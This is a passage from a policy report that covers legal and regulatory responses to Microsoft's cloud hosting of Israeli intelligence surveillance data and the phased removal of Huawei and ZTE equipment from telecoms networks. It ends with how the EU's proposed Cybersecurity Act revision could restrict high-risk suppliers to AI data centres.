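The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under Article 5, an authority can require a licence to export a "cyber-surveillance item" that is not on the regulation's control list if it may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use from its own checks must tell the authority.

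The item must be specially designed for covert surveillance, for example by intercepting or analysing data from telephone networks, and general cloud storage is not. The customised area makes this less clear, but Microsoft says Unit 8200 was interested in Azure's security, and nothing suggests that Azure intercepted the calls. The item must also be exported, but here the recordings travelled into the EU. Transcription or analysis software that Microsoft made available to users in Israel would be more likely than storage to meet both requirements, if Microsoft had adapted it for covert surveillance.

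American law gives the government wider discretion. The Commerce Department considers human rights when it reviews export licences, and in November 2021 it restricted exports to NSO Group, an Israeli company, for supplying spyware to foreign governments. But ordinary storage needs no licence, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips concerns China and other embargoed countries. In 2022 Congress also gave the department power to control Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence services. That power could in principle cover an engineer who builds a system for Unit 8200, but an administration would have to decide to use it against an ally.

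#### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In this case, the Israeli military was the controller and Microsoft was the processor. The GDPR applies to a processor with an establishment in the EU even if the people whose data it handles live elsewhere, so residents of Gaza can rely on it without being customers.

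In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint against Microsoft with the Irish Data Protection Commission on behalf of a group that included Gaza residents (Law Society of Ireland, *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*, 2025). The council sent the commission internal Microsoft files (The Irish Times, *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing*, 2025). The commission is Microsoft's lead data protection regulator for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. It told reporters that it was assessing the complaint (Al-Monitor, 2025), and it doesn't seem to have announced a decision since.

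A foreign controller doesn't come under the GDPR merely by hiring a European processor, according to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The complainants may therefore be unable to use the GDPR to challenge the military's reasons for recording a whole population, which leaves Microsoft's own duties on matters such as security, record-keeping and transfers abroad. A processor must warn its customer if it thinks an instruction breaks EU data protection law, but it can't do so if it doesn't know what the data are. The Board still insists that the EU must not become a "data haven" for ethically unacceptable processing, though it relies partly on other laws to prevent this.

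If Microsoft helped decide what the system was for, the regulator could treat it as a controller, and Microsoft would need a lawful basis for the recordings. The reported daily contact between its engineers and the unit is some evidence for this, but building storage to order is very different from deciding to record a population. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports a separate allegation by Microsoft employees that the company helped remove evidence from European data centres. If true, this could strengthen a case about transfers or cooperation with the regulator. But most of the data reportedly left in August, four months before the complaint, so Microsoft could reply that there was no inquiry to obstruct at the time.

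The maximum fine is 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches of a processor's duties, and 4 per cent for unlawful transfers or breaches of the basic principles. On Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, that is $5.6 billion or $11.3 billion. The regulator has never imposed a fine close to either amount. In 2025 it imposed about €531 million in fines from large inquiries, €530 million of it on TikTok, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. An order to stop the processing would help the people in the recordings more than a fine, but only if it took effect before the data was moved.

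### Whether providers should police their customers

The usual objection is that a provider can't protect third parties without reading its customers' files. Amazon makes a version of this argument, saying that it has no visibility into customers' workloads. A provider can't tell from a bill for 11,500 terabytes whether the files hold phone calls or drone footage. Requiring providers to read all their customers' files would also harm the privacy of far more people than it protected.

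But Microsoft found enough in its own records to act without opening any of the customer's files. When it made the sale, it also knew that the customer was an intelligence agency that wanted a custom-built system. One intelligence source said that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the agency needed storage for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. Microsoft denies having known about the surveillance.

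A law could require providers to ask two questions when a military or intelligence customer orders custom engineering or very large storage: whose data it will hold, and which independent body authorised the collection. If the customer refused to answer, the provider would have to tell a regulator before starting work. In the Azure case, such a law would have prompted these questions in 2022 instead of 2025. Because customers can lie, the law would also need a duty to reopen the questions after a credible allegation, and protection for employees who report one.

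Some people object that a private company has no business judging a state, and Smith wrote that Microsoft is "not a government or a country". Yet Microsoft judged a state, using a term it had written and evidence it didn't publish. Anthropic's later dispute over military use of its models raised much the same problem. A statute would at least give the decision to a regulator whose orders a court can review, though the decision would be no less political. Many European governments want protection against a foreign order to switch off their cloud services, and Israel would see an Irish order to switch off its services in much the same way. The Irish order would differ only if it relied on a published standard and evidence, and came after a hearing.

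The standard is difficult to write because European countries also intercept communications in bulk. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that this can be lawful with strict safeguards, including independent authorisation at the outset. A ban on all "mass surveillance" would therefore go further than European human-rights law. A test based on those safeguards would be fairer. Israel could argue that the system prevents attacks, but it would also have to show who authorised the recording of millions of people, how long it keeps the calls and who checks how officers use them.

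Governments would probably still apply such a test unevenly. The United States restricted exports to police bodies in Xinjiang in 2019 over the repression of Uyghurs, but it has not done the same to an ally's intelligence service. Microsoft has faced more pressure than Amazon or Google, partly because it kept Israeli data in Europe and hadn't signed away its right to suspend service. If only providers like Microsoft face consequences, others have an incentive to sign contracts like Nimbus. Putting the same duty on every large provider would remove that incentive, though it wouldn't stop a government from buying its own servers. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been considerably cheaper than using Azure, while others said the military's servers could not have held so much data.

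## The removal of Huawei and ZTE from telecoms networks

Microsoft could cut off part of Unit 8200's service by disabling some subscriptions. Removing a supplier takes much longer when its equipment is already in the network and has to be replaced. The longest record of this in digital infrastructure concerns Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The United States, the United Kingdom and part of the EU have been pushing them out of their networks since about 2018.

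Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, with revenue of $124 billion in 2024, according to *Backfire*, a report from the US think tank ITIF. It is privately owned but has close ties to the Chinese government. ZTE is smaller and partly state-owned.

A mobile network has a core, which controls the network and carries its combined traffic, and a radio network of base stations that phones connect to. Fibre and microwave links, known as the transport network, join the two. An intruder in the core might be able to follow or interrupt calls across a country, whereas a base station serves only the area around it. Most governments therefore started with the core when removing Huawei and ZTE.

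### What inspectors found

Governments feared that China could order Huawei to spy through its equipment or switch it off. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a supplier that maintains a network usually has some remote access to it.

The best public technical evidence comes from the UK. From 2010 Huawei funded a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products, and British officials later led a board that oversaw the work. In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and could offer only limited assurance that the UK could manage the risks. The staff also had trouble confirming that the source code they read matched the code running in British networks. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

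Evidence of actual spying is weaker. In 2020 American officials told reporters that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the interfaces meant for police wiretaps, but they published no proof. In 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported on an internal study from 2010, which found that Huawei staff could have listened to calls on the network of KPN, a Dutch operator. KPN replied that it had never established that Huawei staff had listened to calls.

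Excluding a vendor also leaves networks open to attack by other routes. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the largest US carriers. These carriers had hardly any Huawei equipment, so a ban on it would not have prevented the attack.

The case for exclusion therefore depends mostly on what Huawei could be forced to do in future. A Swedish appeal court accepted this reasoning in 2022, finding it fair to assume that Huawei products in central functions of the 5G network "can cause harm to Sweden's security", according to AFP's *Huawei loses Swedish appeal over 5G ban* (2022). That seems reasonable for the core of the network, because waiting for proof would mean waiting until an attack. The argument gets weaker as the equipment gets less important, and courts have since had to deal with that problem.

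### Three designs

| | US Covered List | UK Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | EU 5G toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress or a national-security body makes the finding; the telecoms regulator lists the equipment | A government minister | Each member state |
| Criteria | Unacceptable risk to national security, and what the equipment can do in a network | National security and proportionality, considering ownership, home country, quality and supply | Risk of foreign interference, quality, and reliability of supply |
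| Deadline | One year from a carrier's first payment, with extensions | Dated steps from 2023 to the end of 2027 | No common date |
| Who pays | The federal government, for smaller carriers | Operators | Mostly operators |
| Progress | Most funded projects unfinished in 2024 | Core largely done; 5G radio under way | Concrete restrictions in only 10 or 11 member states |

In the United States, federal agencies already faced purchasing bans when the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law in March 2020. The Act requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to keep a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC cannot add a company on its own judgment. Carriers may not spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and since November 2022 the FCC has also refused to authorise new Huawei telecoms equipment for sale.

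Only carriers that take federal telecoms subsidies, most of them small and rural, had to remove old equipment. Other carriers could lawfully keep theirs. Huawei could also still update its software through a route that, according to ITIF, a Commerce Department rule closed in December 2024, more than four years after the Act.

### How the US bill grew

Small American carriers bought from Huawei because it was cheap. The House intelligence committee warned companies against Huawei and ZTE in October 2012, but nobody stopped rural carriers from buying, and Congress voted money for removal only in December 2020:

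- December 2020: Congress appropriates $1.9 billion.
- Early 2022: carriers apply for about $5.6 billion.
- Mid-2022: the FCC accepts about $4.98 billion of this as reasonable, which leaves a shortfall of about $3.08 billion.
- December 2024: Congress lets the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it from a spectrum auction.

For two and a half years the FCC could offer carriers only about 39.5 per cent of their approved costs. A carrier with approved costs of $10 million would have been promised about $3.95 million and would have had to find the rest itself, for a network that would serve its customers no better than before. In May 2024 the FCC's chairwoman told Congress that almost 40 per cent of the participating carriers could not finish without more money. Most projects were still incomplete, and the FCC kept extending the one-year deadline.

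The delay also weakened security, because equipment that Congress considered an unacceptable risk stayed in use while Congress argued about who would pay to remove it. If the government had barred subsidised purchases soon after the 2012 warning, carriers would not have added more of the equipment, and much of what they already had would have worn out by the early 2020s. Congress could also have asked carriers for an inventory before setting the first appropriation, which covered less than two fifths of the eventual cost.

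### The UK's dated directions

In January 2020 the UK decided to keep Huawei out of the core and limit it to 35 per cent of the radio network. Six months later it banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered complete removal from 5G by the end of 2027. American export law had changed in between, though the Chinese law and the defects found in Banbury had not. In May the US government restricted the supply of foreign-made chips to Huawei, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products Huawei would have to redesign with other components.

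Ministers first relied on operators' cooperation. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 then allowed a minister to designate a vendor if necessary for national security, and to direct operators in how they may use its products. Each direction must be proportionate. Ofcom can collect evidence on compliance, and the minister can fine an operator that does not comply up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover or £100,000 a day.

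In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent directions to 35 operators. The operators had to remove Huawei from the core by the end of 2023, meet the 35 per cent cap in 5G and full-fibre access networks by October 2023, and remove the rest of Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government had already postponed the core deadline by 11 months, and BT still missed it for a small part of its traffic. The government did not designate ZTE, but the National Cyber Security Centre had advised operators in 2018 not to use it.

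Operators pay for the removal. In 2020 the government estimated that it would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years. The government avoided paying compensation partly because it gave operators seven years' notice, which let them replace much of the equipment when they would have done so anyway. The long notice also means that some British base stations will run on Huawei equipment for more than seven years after the government decided it must be removed.

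### The voluntary EU toolbox

The EU's member states, with the Commission and the cybersecurity agency ENISA, agreed the 5G toolbox in January 2020. It recommends that each country assess its suppliers, restrict high-risk ones and, where necessary, exclude them from the most sensitive parts of the network, but governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

Only 10 or 11 EU member states had adopted concrete legal restrictions on high-risk suppliers, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. The others relied on general powers or unfinished legislation. ITIF counted Hungary, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands among the US allies that still had Huawei equipment in their 5G networks in September 2025, while Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania were phasing it out.

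Countries that did act used different methods. Sweden's regulator banned Huawei and ZTE before it auctioned 5G frequencies, and France declined to renew licences for Huawei equipment as they expired, according to CursDeGuvernare's *17 CEO ai unor companii de telecomunicații europene avertizează Comisia*. Romania lets operators use only manufacturers that the government has authorised, on the binding advice of its defence council. Germany negotiated with its operators. They have until the end of 2026 to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their core networks and until the end of 2029 to replace the management software of their radio networks, but they can keep the antennas.

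The Swedish method is probably the cheapest, because an operator learns what it may not install before it pays for the frequencies. But it only helps with new networks, and Huawei had already supplied the 4G equipment in much of Europe. Early 5G runs on top of a 4G network, so an operator that has to drop Huawei's 5G antennas may have to replace older equipment too.

The toolbox relied on governments to impose a cost on their own operators for a benefit partly shared with neighbouring countries. Unsurprisingly, the countries with the most Huawei equipment were often the slowest to act. The Commission now wants to revise the EU Cybersecurity Act to make removal compulsory, with three years to comply.

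### What removal would cost in the EU

The Commission expects removal to cost €3–4 billion a year for three years. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's association, puts the total at €30–40 billion, according to iDNES.cz's *Vyřazení čínské techniky ze sítí vyjde na 35 miliard eur, tvrdí studie*. Much of the difference arises because the Commission's figure covers only mobile networks, for which GSMA Intelligence estimates €16–22 billion. GSMA Intelligence also includes €9–12 billion for transport networks and about €5 billion for fixed lines. For mobile networks alone, its estimate is less than twice the Commission's.

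Seven operator groups, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Vodafone, commissioned the study and supplied data from their own inventories. They serve 258 million of the EU's 588 million mobile connections, and GSMA Intelligence extrapolated to the rest. According to Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa*, the editor of the trade publication Light Reading objects that the GSMA gets much of its funding from Huawei, a leading exhibitor at its annual congress. Huawei denies any role in the study, and the editor accepts that findings from a poor source can still be correct.

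Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who directs the Brussels think tank ECIPE, raises a better objection. He points out that the figures are gross, whereas a fair estimate would subtract the equipment that operators would have replaced anyway. But the study also leaves out the remaining book value of the discarded equipment and the cost of any interruptions. The true figure for mobile networks could be above or below €16–22 billion, and the Commission's estimate, which doesn't use operators' data, can't show which.

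Fewer suppliers could also raise prices. GSMA Intelligence measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares in per cent. In mobile equipment the index would rise from 2,901 to 4,816, equivalent to going from about 3.4 equal suppliers to 2.1. From this, GSMA Intelligence estimates that mobile equipment prices would rise by 24 per cent, though it describes its model as indicative and warns against adding this effect to the replacement cost. Nokia would be the only large supplier left for passive optical networks, which bring fibre to homes.

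In September 2026 the heads of 17 telecoms companies cited the €40 billion figure in an open letter asking the EU to change course. They asked for looser merger rules in the same letter, so they were also bargaining.

### Elisa Eesti and the limits on national security

European governments have mostly left these costs with the operators, and some operators have gone to court. The leading case involves Elisa Eesti, one of Estonia's three national mobile operators, whose core network came from Ericsson and Nokia and whose radio network came from Huawei. In 2022 it applied for permission to use the Huawei equipment, as Estonian law required. The authorities granted only a time-limited permit, mainly because of the manufacturer rather than any feature of the equipment.

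Estonian law assesses a supplier on 12 criteria. These include whether the supplier's home country respects democracy and human rights, has carried out cyberattacks on EU states, and can give the supplier orders without independent judicial control. Elisa argued that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was or what damage it could do. The Tallinn court referred six questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

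Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, gave her opinion on 19 March 2026. She considers that a member state may in principle exclude equipment, including equipment already in use, because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24*, 2026).

Her main conditions are these:

- EU law still applies. National security is each state's own responsibility, but a state that invokes it must still act proportionately and accept judicial review.
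- A general suspicion is not enough. The authority must assess the particular equipment, how the operator will use it and what risks follow.
- The authority may treat a foreign manufacturer differently from a European one, and may consider the state where it is based.
- The operator normally gets no compensation, unless a national court finds its burden disproportionately heavy.

Under the opinion, an authority can consider a supplier's origin if it explains how that origin makes the specific equipment a risk in the place where it is used. Jones Day's *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (2026) quotes the required standard as a risk that is "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious". Some press coverage therefore went too far in presenting the opinion as a defeat for the bans. ECO's *Justiça europeia contradiz a proposta do Regulamento da UE sobre Cibersegurança*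 (2026), for example, presented it as contradicting the Commission's plans for a binding rule.

Estonia may well meet it. MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that Ćapeta would let national authorities draw on the EU's joint risk assessments and the toolbox, which identify Huawei as a materially higher risk than other suppliers. The toolbox is not binding, but a government that follows it would have better evidence in court. Those assessments cover 5G in general, however, and the Tallinn court will have to decide whether they contain enough about Elisa's base stations, as opposed to its European-made core.

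Judges also have to review secret evidence. Ćapeta accepts that courts can't make the technical and political assessment themselves, but the authority must give reasonable explanations, and courts can use special procedures to examine sensitive material. An operator might therefore lose its equipment because of intelligence it never sees. That is uncomfortable, but the alternatives are to publish the intelligence or not to use it.

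On compensation, she treats the measure as a limit on how Elisa may use its property, not a deprivation of it. The national court should ask whether the company had enough time to adapt, counting from when the government first proposed the law, and whether a prudent operator could have seen the ban coming. By that test, an early announcement reduces what a state may later owe, even if the law takes years. An operator that bought Huawei equipment in 2012 has a much better claim than one that bought it in 2021.

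Her opinion does not bind the Court. The judgment was still pending in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, and the Court doesn't seem to have ruled since. Jones Day expected a ruling by the end of the year.

On 1 July, the Bucharest Court of Appeal suspended Huawei's challenge to its exclusion from Romania's 5G networks until the Court rules in the Estonian Huawei dispute (Moise, *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*, 2026). Huawei argues in the Romanian case that the state made no objective assessment or concrete findings about the company. Denmark's government has acknowledged that the Court's ruling could affect its own telecoms security law (MLex, *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute*, 2026).

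An opinion in a second case, Autovici, points in the same direction. It concerns a Lithuanian law that excludes companies from public contracts on security grounds. According to Mondaq's summary, each exclusion needs up-to-date evidence, a link to the particular contract and a duration set for the individual company, with regular review. A permanent blacklist would have trouble meeting the duration and review requirement. If the Court applied the same idea to telecoms, governments would have to reassess Huawei periodically. None of the three designs makes such reassessment a central requirement.

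### The Danish state has to pay

On 24 June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to compensate TDC NET, Denmark's largest digital-infrastructure operator, for removing Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). TDC NET had used the equipment since 2011 in a system that sends many signals down one fibre, each on its own wavelength of light. In 2023 the Centre for Cybersecurity ordered the company to remove the equipment.

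Danish law gave the centre this power in 2021, but the centre can use it only if milder measures can't effectively protect the state's security. Anyone whose property a ban in effect expropriates must receive full compensation, according to the text on Retsinformation, the official legal database.

The Eastern High Court in Copenhagen held that this had happened. TDC NET had built the system in good faith over many years, and the ban in practice meant replacing all of it. The court added that the order was "specifically directed at TDC NET and went beyond ordinary regulation". It awarded 80 million kroner, about $12 million, of the 195 million the company had claimed. It is unclear whether either side has appealed.

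The judgment is compatible with Ćapeta's opinion, because she was interpreting the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the Danish constitution can give owners more protection. But satisfying both is awkward for governments, since she thinks EU law requires a specific assessment, while in Denmark an order aimed at a single company is more likely to count as expropriation. A government could probably satisfy both by assessing a type of equipment in detail and then applying the result to every operator that uses it. TDC NET's claim might have been weaker if a rule had given all Danish operators the same seven years.

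Similar claims are pending or possible elsewhere. The Portuguese operator MEO is suing the state for €82 million over a 2023 ban that it says forced expensive changes to its 5G network, according to TelecomTV's *Meo launches €82m legal action against Portugal over Huawei 5G ban*. In France, SFR and Bouygues Telecom had considered seeking compensation, though according to Univers Freebox's *Huawei : l’Europe considérée comme dans son droit pour bannir les antennes*, the opinion has weakened their position. Polish operators warn that smaller local companies could not bear the cost, according to Telepolis' *Unia dokręca śrubę Huawei. Telekomy zostaną bez odszkodowań*. If so, those companies are the most likely to meet the test of a disproportionate burden.

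### Whether American pressure strengthened Huawei

ITIF argues that the US export controls that began in 2019, which stopped American companies from selling parts and software to Huawei, made Huawei a stronger and more innovative company. However, ITIF supports network bans, which stop carriers from buying Huawei's products, and wants more countries to adopt them.

In 2019 American firms made up 33 of Huawei's 92 main suppliers. Huawei had been preparing for a cut-off since about 2012, and with Chinese state support it replaced many of the American products. It launched its own operating system and claims to have replaced more than 13,000 components. ITIF estimates that American companies lost over $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment was 29 per cent in early 2018 and 31 per cent in 2024.

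These figures are good evidence that the controls failed to cripple Huawei, but weaker evidence that the controls strengthened it, because nobody knows how large its share would have become without them. ITIF itself reports that Huawei's revenue had not fully recovered. Its share of world smartphone shipments fell from 20 per cent to almost nothing and had risen to only 4 per cent by the end of 2024. The claims about replaced components come from Huawei, which has a strong incentive to appear independent.

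Huawei could lose the American, British and Swedish 5G markets and still hold its market position, because it has China and many other countries. ITIF counts 3.2 billion people outside China who live in countries whose 5G networks rely on Huawei. This hardly matters if a ban is meant to protect a particular network, but it makes a ban by a minority of customers a poor way to shrink the supplier.

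### From base stations to AI data centres

The biggest difference is how long the equipment lasts. Suppose an operator's equipment comes from an excluded supplier, is evenly spread in age, and loses value at a steady rate. Suppose also that a government bans new purchases today and demands complete removal in three years.

| | Accelerators that last 5 years | Telecoms equipment that lasts 10 years |
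|---|---|---|
| Still in use at the deadline | 40% | 70% |
| Average life left in what remains | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Share of the original purchase price lost | 8% | 24.5% |

The last row multiplies the share still in use by the share of its life that remains: 0.4 × 1/5 for accelerators and 0.7 × 3.5/10 for telecoms equipment. A ban on new purchases would be enough to phase out most accelerators by the deadline, and if a court awarded compensation, the government would owe less than it would for telecoms equipment. A real AI company may lose more than the table suggests, because it has probably bought most of its chips recently. If all its chips were a year old, they would all still be running at the deadline, and the company would lose 20 per cent of the purchase price. Buildings, power supply and cooling last much longer, but they usually come from other suppliers.

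AI chips are harder to replace than telecoms equipment. An operator that drops Huawei's antennas can buy from Ericsson or Nokia, whose equipment follows the same international standards. Nvidia dominates the accelerator market, Google and Amazon design their chips largely for their own data centres, and a developer who changes chips may have to rewrite software. A European or American rule against Chinese accelerators would cost little at present, because few operators there have any, but a rule against American ones would leave most European data centres with no adequate substitute. The GSMA study's concern about prices would apply much more strongly to accelerators than to base stations.

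The distinction between core and radio network carries over fairly well to data centres. Administrators use a management network to start, stop and update thousands of servers, and a supplier with access to it could disable all of them. An accelerator in a sealed enclave like the one in the SL5 draft gives a foreign supplier far less opportunity to do harm. Under Ćapeta's test, an authority that wanted to ban a supplier from both would need to explain each ban. It would be sensible to start with the management network and the switches, and to cover firmware updates from the first day, which the American rules did not do.

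Who pays for replacement depends on the operator. Amazon or Microsoft could afford to replace equipment early, but a neocloud that borrowed to buy its chips is in a position closer to that of the rural carrier in Montana. If a government plans to compensate such companies, it should count their equipment before it approves the funding.

The UK's experience also shows a risk that doesn't show up in an inventory. British officials came to see Huawei as unacceptable within six months because a third country cut off the company's supply of chips. A data-centre operator could face the same problem if its supplier passes every test but another government's export rules later force the supplier to change its components.

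## The revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act: a general rule on high-risk suppliers

European governments have each restricted Huawei separately, mostly under telecoms laws that don't cover servers or AI chips. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, that would create a single EU procedure for restricting suppliers in 18 critical sectors. The Commission could ban equipment from suppliers that a foreign state might influence, in data centres as well as in mobile networks. The proposal also allowed it to designate a whole country as a cybersecurity concern, but EU governments reportedly dropped that power in late November because they feared Chinese retaliation.

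### Non-technical risk

A non-technical risk comes from a supplier's circumstances, so it can exist even if the product has no technical flaw that engineers could find by examining it. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) describes it as the likelihood that a foreign state could influence a supplier in ways that disrupt its service or put hidden vulnerabilities in its products. The recitals of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also include supply interruptions, particularly where customers depend on one supplier's technology.

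The current Act, adopted in 2019, set up voluntary certificates for technical security. The Commission now accepts that the Act did not anticipate non-technical risks, and that this gap helped stall the certificates for cloud services and 5G.

To decide whether a country poses a "serious and structural" risk, the Commission would take into account:

- laws that make companies report software or hardware vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them;
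- independent evidence that the authorities demand such reports in practice;
- a lack of courts or democratic controls that could correct these problems;
- substantiated information about cyberattacks by groups controlled from the country, and its failure to help stop them;
- findings from EU risk assessments, member states or international organisations.

The Commission could prove that a country has a reporting law, as China does, by citing the law. Attacks are harder to prove because intelligence agencies hold much of the best evidence and rarely want to publish it. The proposal doesn't specify how many of these elements the Commission must find, or how to weigh them.

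All this evidence concerns a government's laws and conduct, so a supplier can't rebut it by opening its source code to inspectors, as Huawei did in the UK. Huawei objected that the proposal would exclude suppliers based on country of origin instead of "factual evidence and technical standards", according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026). China's trade promotion agency called the criteria vague and incompatible with world trade rules, according to *Generalized security excuses to bar specific suppliers* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

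Huawei's objection is weak on the facts about China, since a reporting law is factual evidence, but stronger on the consequences for individual suppliers. Once the Commission had designated China, a small Chinese maker of cooling controls could receive the same status as Huawei, even if no official had ever contacted it. Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain* similarly criticises the proposal for identifying suppliers by where they are established and who owns or controls them, not by specific cybersecurity concerns. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants clear criteria, thresholds and timelines for each designation.

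### From risk assessment to prohibition

The procedure has six main steps:

1. The Commission or at least three member states request a risk assessment of a supply chain. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which national cybersecurity authorities work with the Commission and ENISA, has six months to complete it.
2. The Commission may designate a country, using that assessment or other sources, such as a public statement by a member state.
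3. It lists the suppliers that are established in the country or under its control.
4. It identifies "key ICT assets", which Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* describes as components, systems or services whose failure or manipulation could significantly affect a critical sector.
5. It chooses measures, which range from keeping data in the EU to a ban on the suppliers' components.
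6. Companies that already use banned components remove them within a set period.

If the Commission has good reason to suspect a significant cyber threat, it can carry out the assessment itself after consulting member states. Hogan Lovells says the EU could also designate an individual company.

The definition of a high-risk supplier covers companies established in a designated country and companies elsewhere that are controlled by that country's government, one of its nationals or a company established there. A Berlin software firm whose controlling owner is a Chinese citizen could be a high-risk supplier if the Commission designated China. The proposal lets suppliers apply for an exemption, which would be most valuable to a firm like this one, whose only link to China is its owner's nationality.

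High-risk status has some consequences even without a separate ban. A high-risk supplier can't help write European cybersecurity standards, hold an EU cybersecurity certificate, or bid for public contracts to supply components for key ICT assets. It is also excluded from many EU-funded programmes. Losing the right to a certificate could hurt a cloud provider, because the two middle levels of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act require one where a certification scheme exists.

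The Commission would need to take a further decision to ban components in private companies. It could prohibit specified types of company from using, installing or integrating them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*. National authorities would enforce the ban, and the proposal provides for fines. The duty falls on the user of the equipment, so a cloud provider, rather than the manufacturer, would risk a fine for keeping a banned switch.

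The proposal specifies a removal period only for mobile networks, whose operators would have 36 months from publication of the supplier list. The Commission would set the periods for fixed and satellite networks later. Member states could keep or adopt stricter rules in any sector.

### How a ban could reach an AI data centre

The Act would cover a cloud provider in Marseille that rents out 20,000 accelerators. Free Malaysia Today lists cloud services and semiconductors among the 18 sectors, but the legal text uses the sectors and types of company from NIS2. An AI developer that built a data centre only for its own models might therefore not be covered, as can happen under NIS2.

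The provider's equipment would come under a ban only if the Commission decided that a particular component was a key ICT asset, that its supplier was high-risk, and that cloud providers must stop using it. The proposal leaves several questions open:

| Component | Why it could be a key asset | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Management software | A hostile update could stop every server | Whether free software counts if a high-risk supplier's engineers wrote much of it |
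| Network switches | Losing a central switch could cut off thousands of accelerators | Whether the small switches in each rack also count |
| Servers | A control chip on the main board can restart or reprogram the machine remotely | Whether the supplier is the server's brand or the maker of the control chip |
| Accelerators | One faulty update could disable every chip of the same model | Whether to judge the effect of losing one chip or all of them |

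Accelerators are a harder case than management software. Customers will hardly notice if one of the 20,000 fails, so the Commission would have to argue that a shared update could disable all of them at once. That argument is reasonable if the supplier can send updates directly, but much weaker if the provider first tests each update on a separate machine.

A ban on "integrating" components could also cover a European-branded server with a banned control chip inside. The exclusion from public contracts seems narrower, because it stops the high-risk supplier itself from taking part. A European assembler might still be able to bid with a server that contains the supplier's chip. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the exclusion to the product as well as the bidder.

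The recitals treat dependence on one supplier as a source of non-technical risk, and European data centres depend heavily on accelerators from Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls. But the criteria for designating a country mostly concern vulnerability reporting and state-sponsored attacks, and don't expressly mention export bans or sanctions. The Commission could consider these through the findings of an EU risk assessment, but it looks very unlikely to designate the United States. A requirement to buy from several suppliers would better address the dependence on Nvidia.

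If three member states requested an assessment of AI data centres on 1 March 2028, the Cooperation Group would have until 1 September to complete it. If the remaining decisions took another year, a ban on new purchases would start in September 2029. If the Commission also applied the 36-month removal period for mobile networks, the Marseille provider would have until 1 September 2032 to remove the supplier's accelerators. Those bought on the day of the request would be four and a half years old by that deadline and nearly due for replacement anyway. But the provider could keep buying from the supplier until the ban, and the newest chips would be only three years old at the deadline. Stopping new purchases early would therefore do more than shortening the removal period, and it would cost the provider less.

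### Whether the EU may decide

The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that governments generally supported a stronger ENISA and faster certification. They had more concerns about the rules on suppliers, asking how the Commission would identify key assets and high-risk suppliers and how far the measures would reach. Several entered scrutiny reservations, meaning they had not yet committed themselves. The presidency planned compromise texts on ENISA and certification for June, but not on suppliers.

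Several governments also asked the Council's lawyers to examine the legal basis. The Commission relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Irish law firm Philip Lee argues that decisions about who may supply critical infrastructure should stay with institutions accountable to the Irish people.

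The Commission argues that 27 different rules on the same supplier divide the market. A telecoms company or cloud provider operating in five countries might have to remove a switch in two but could keep it in the other three. That is a real obstacle to trade, but Article 114 doesn't cover every difference between national laws. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did not help the internal market. CSA2 is also vulnerable because it lets member states add stricter rules, so the same company might still face different bans in different countries.

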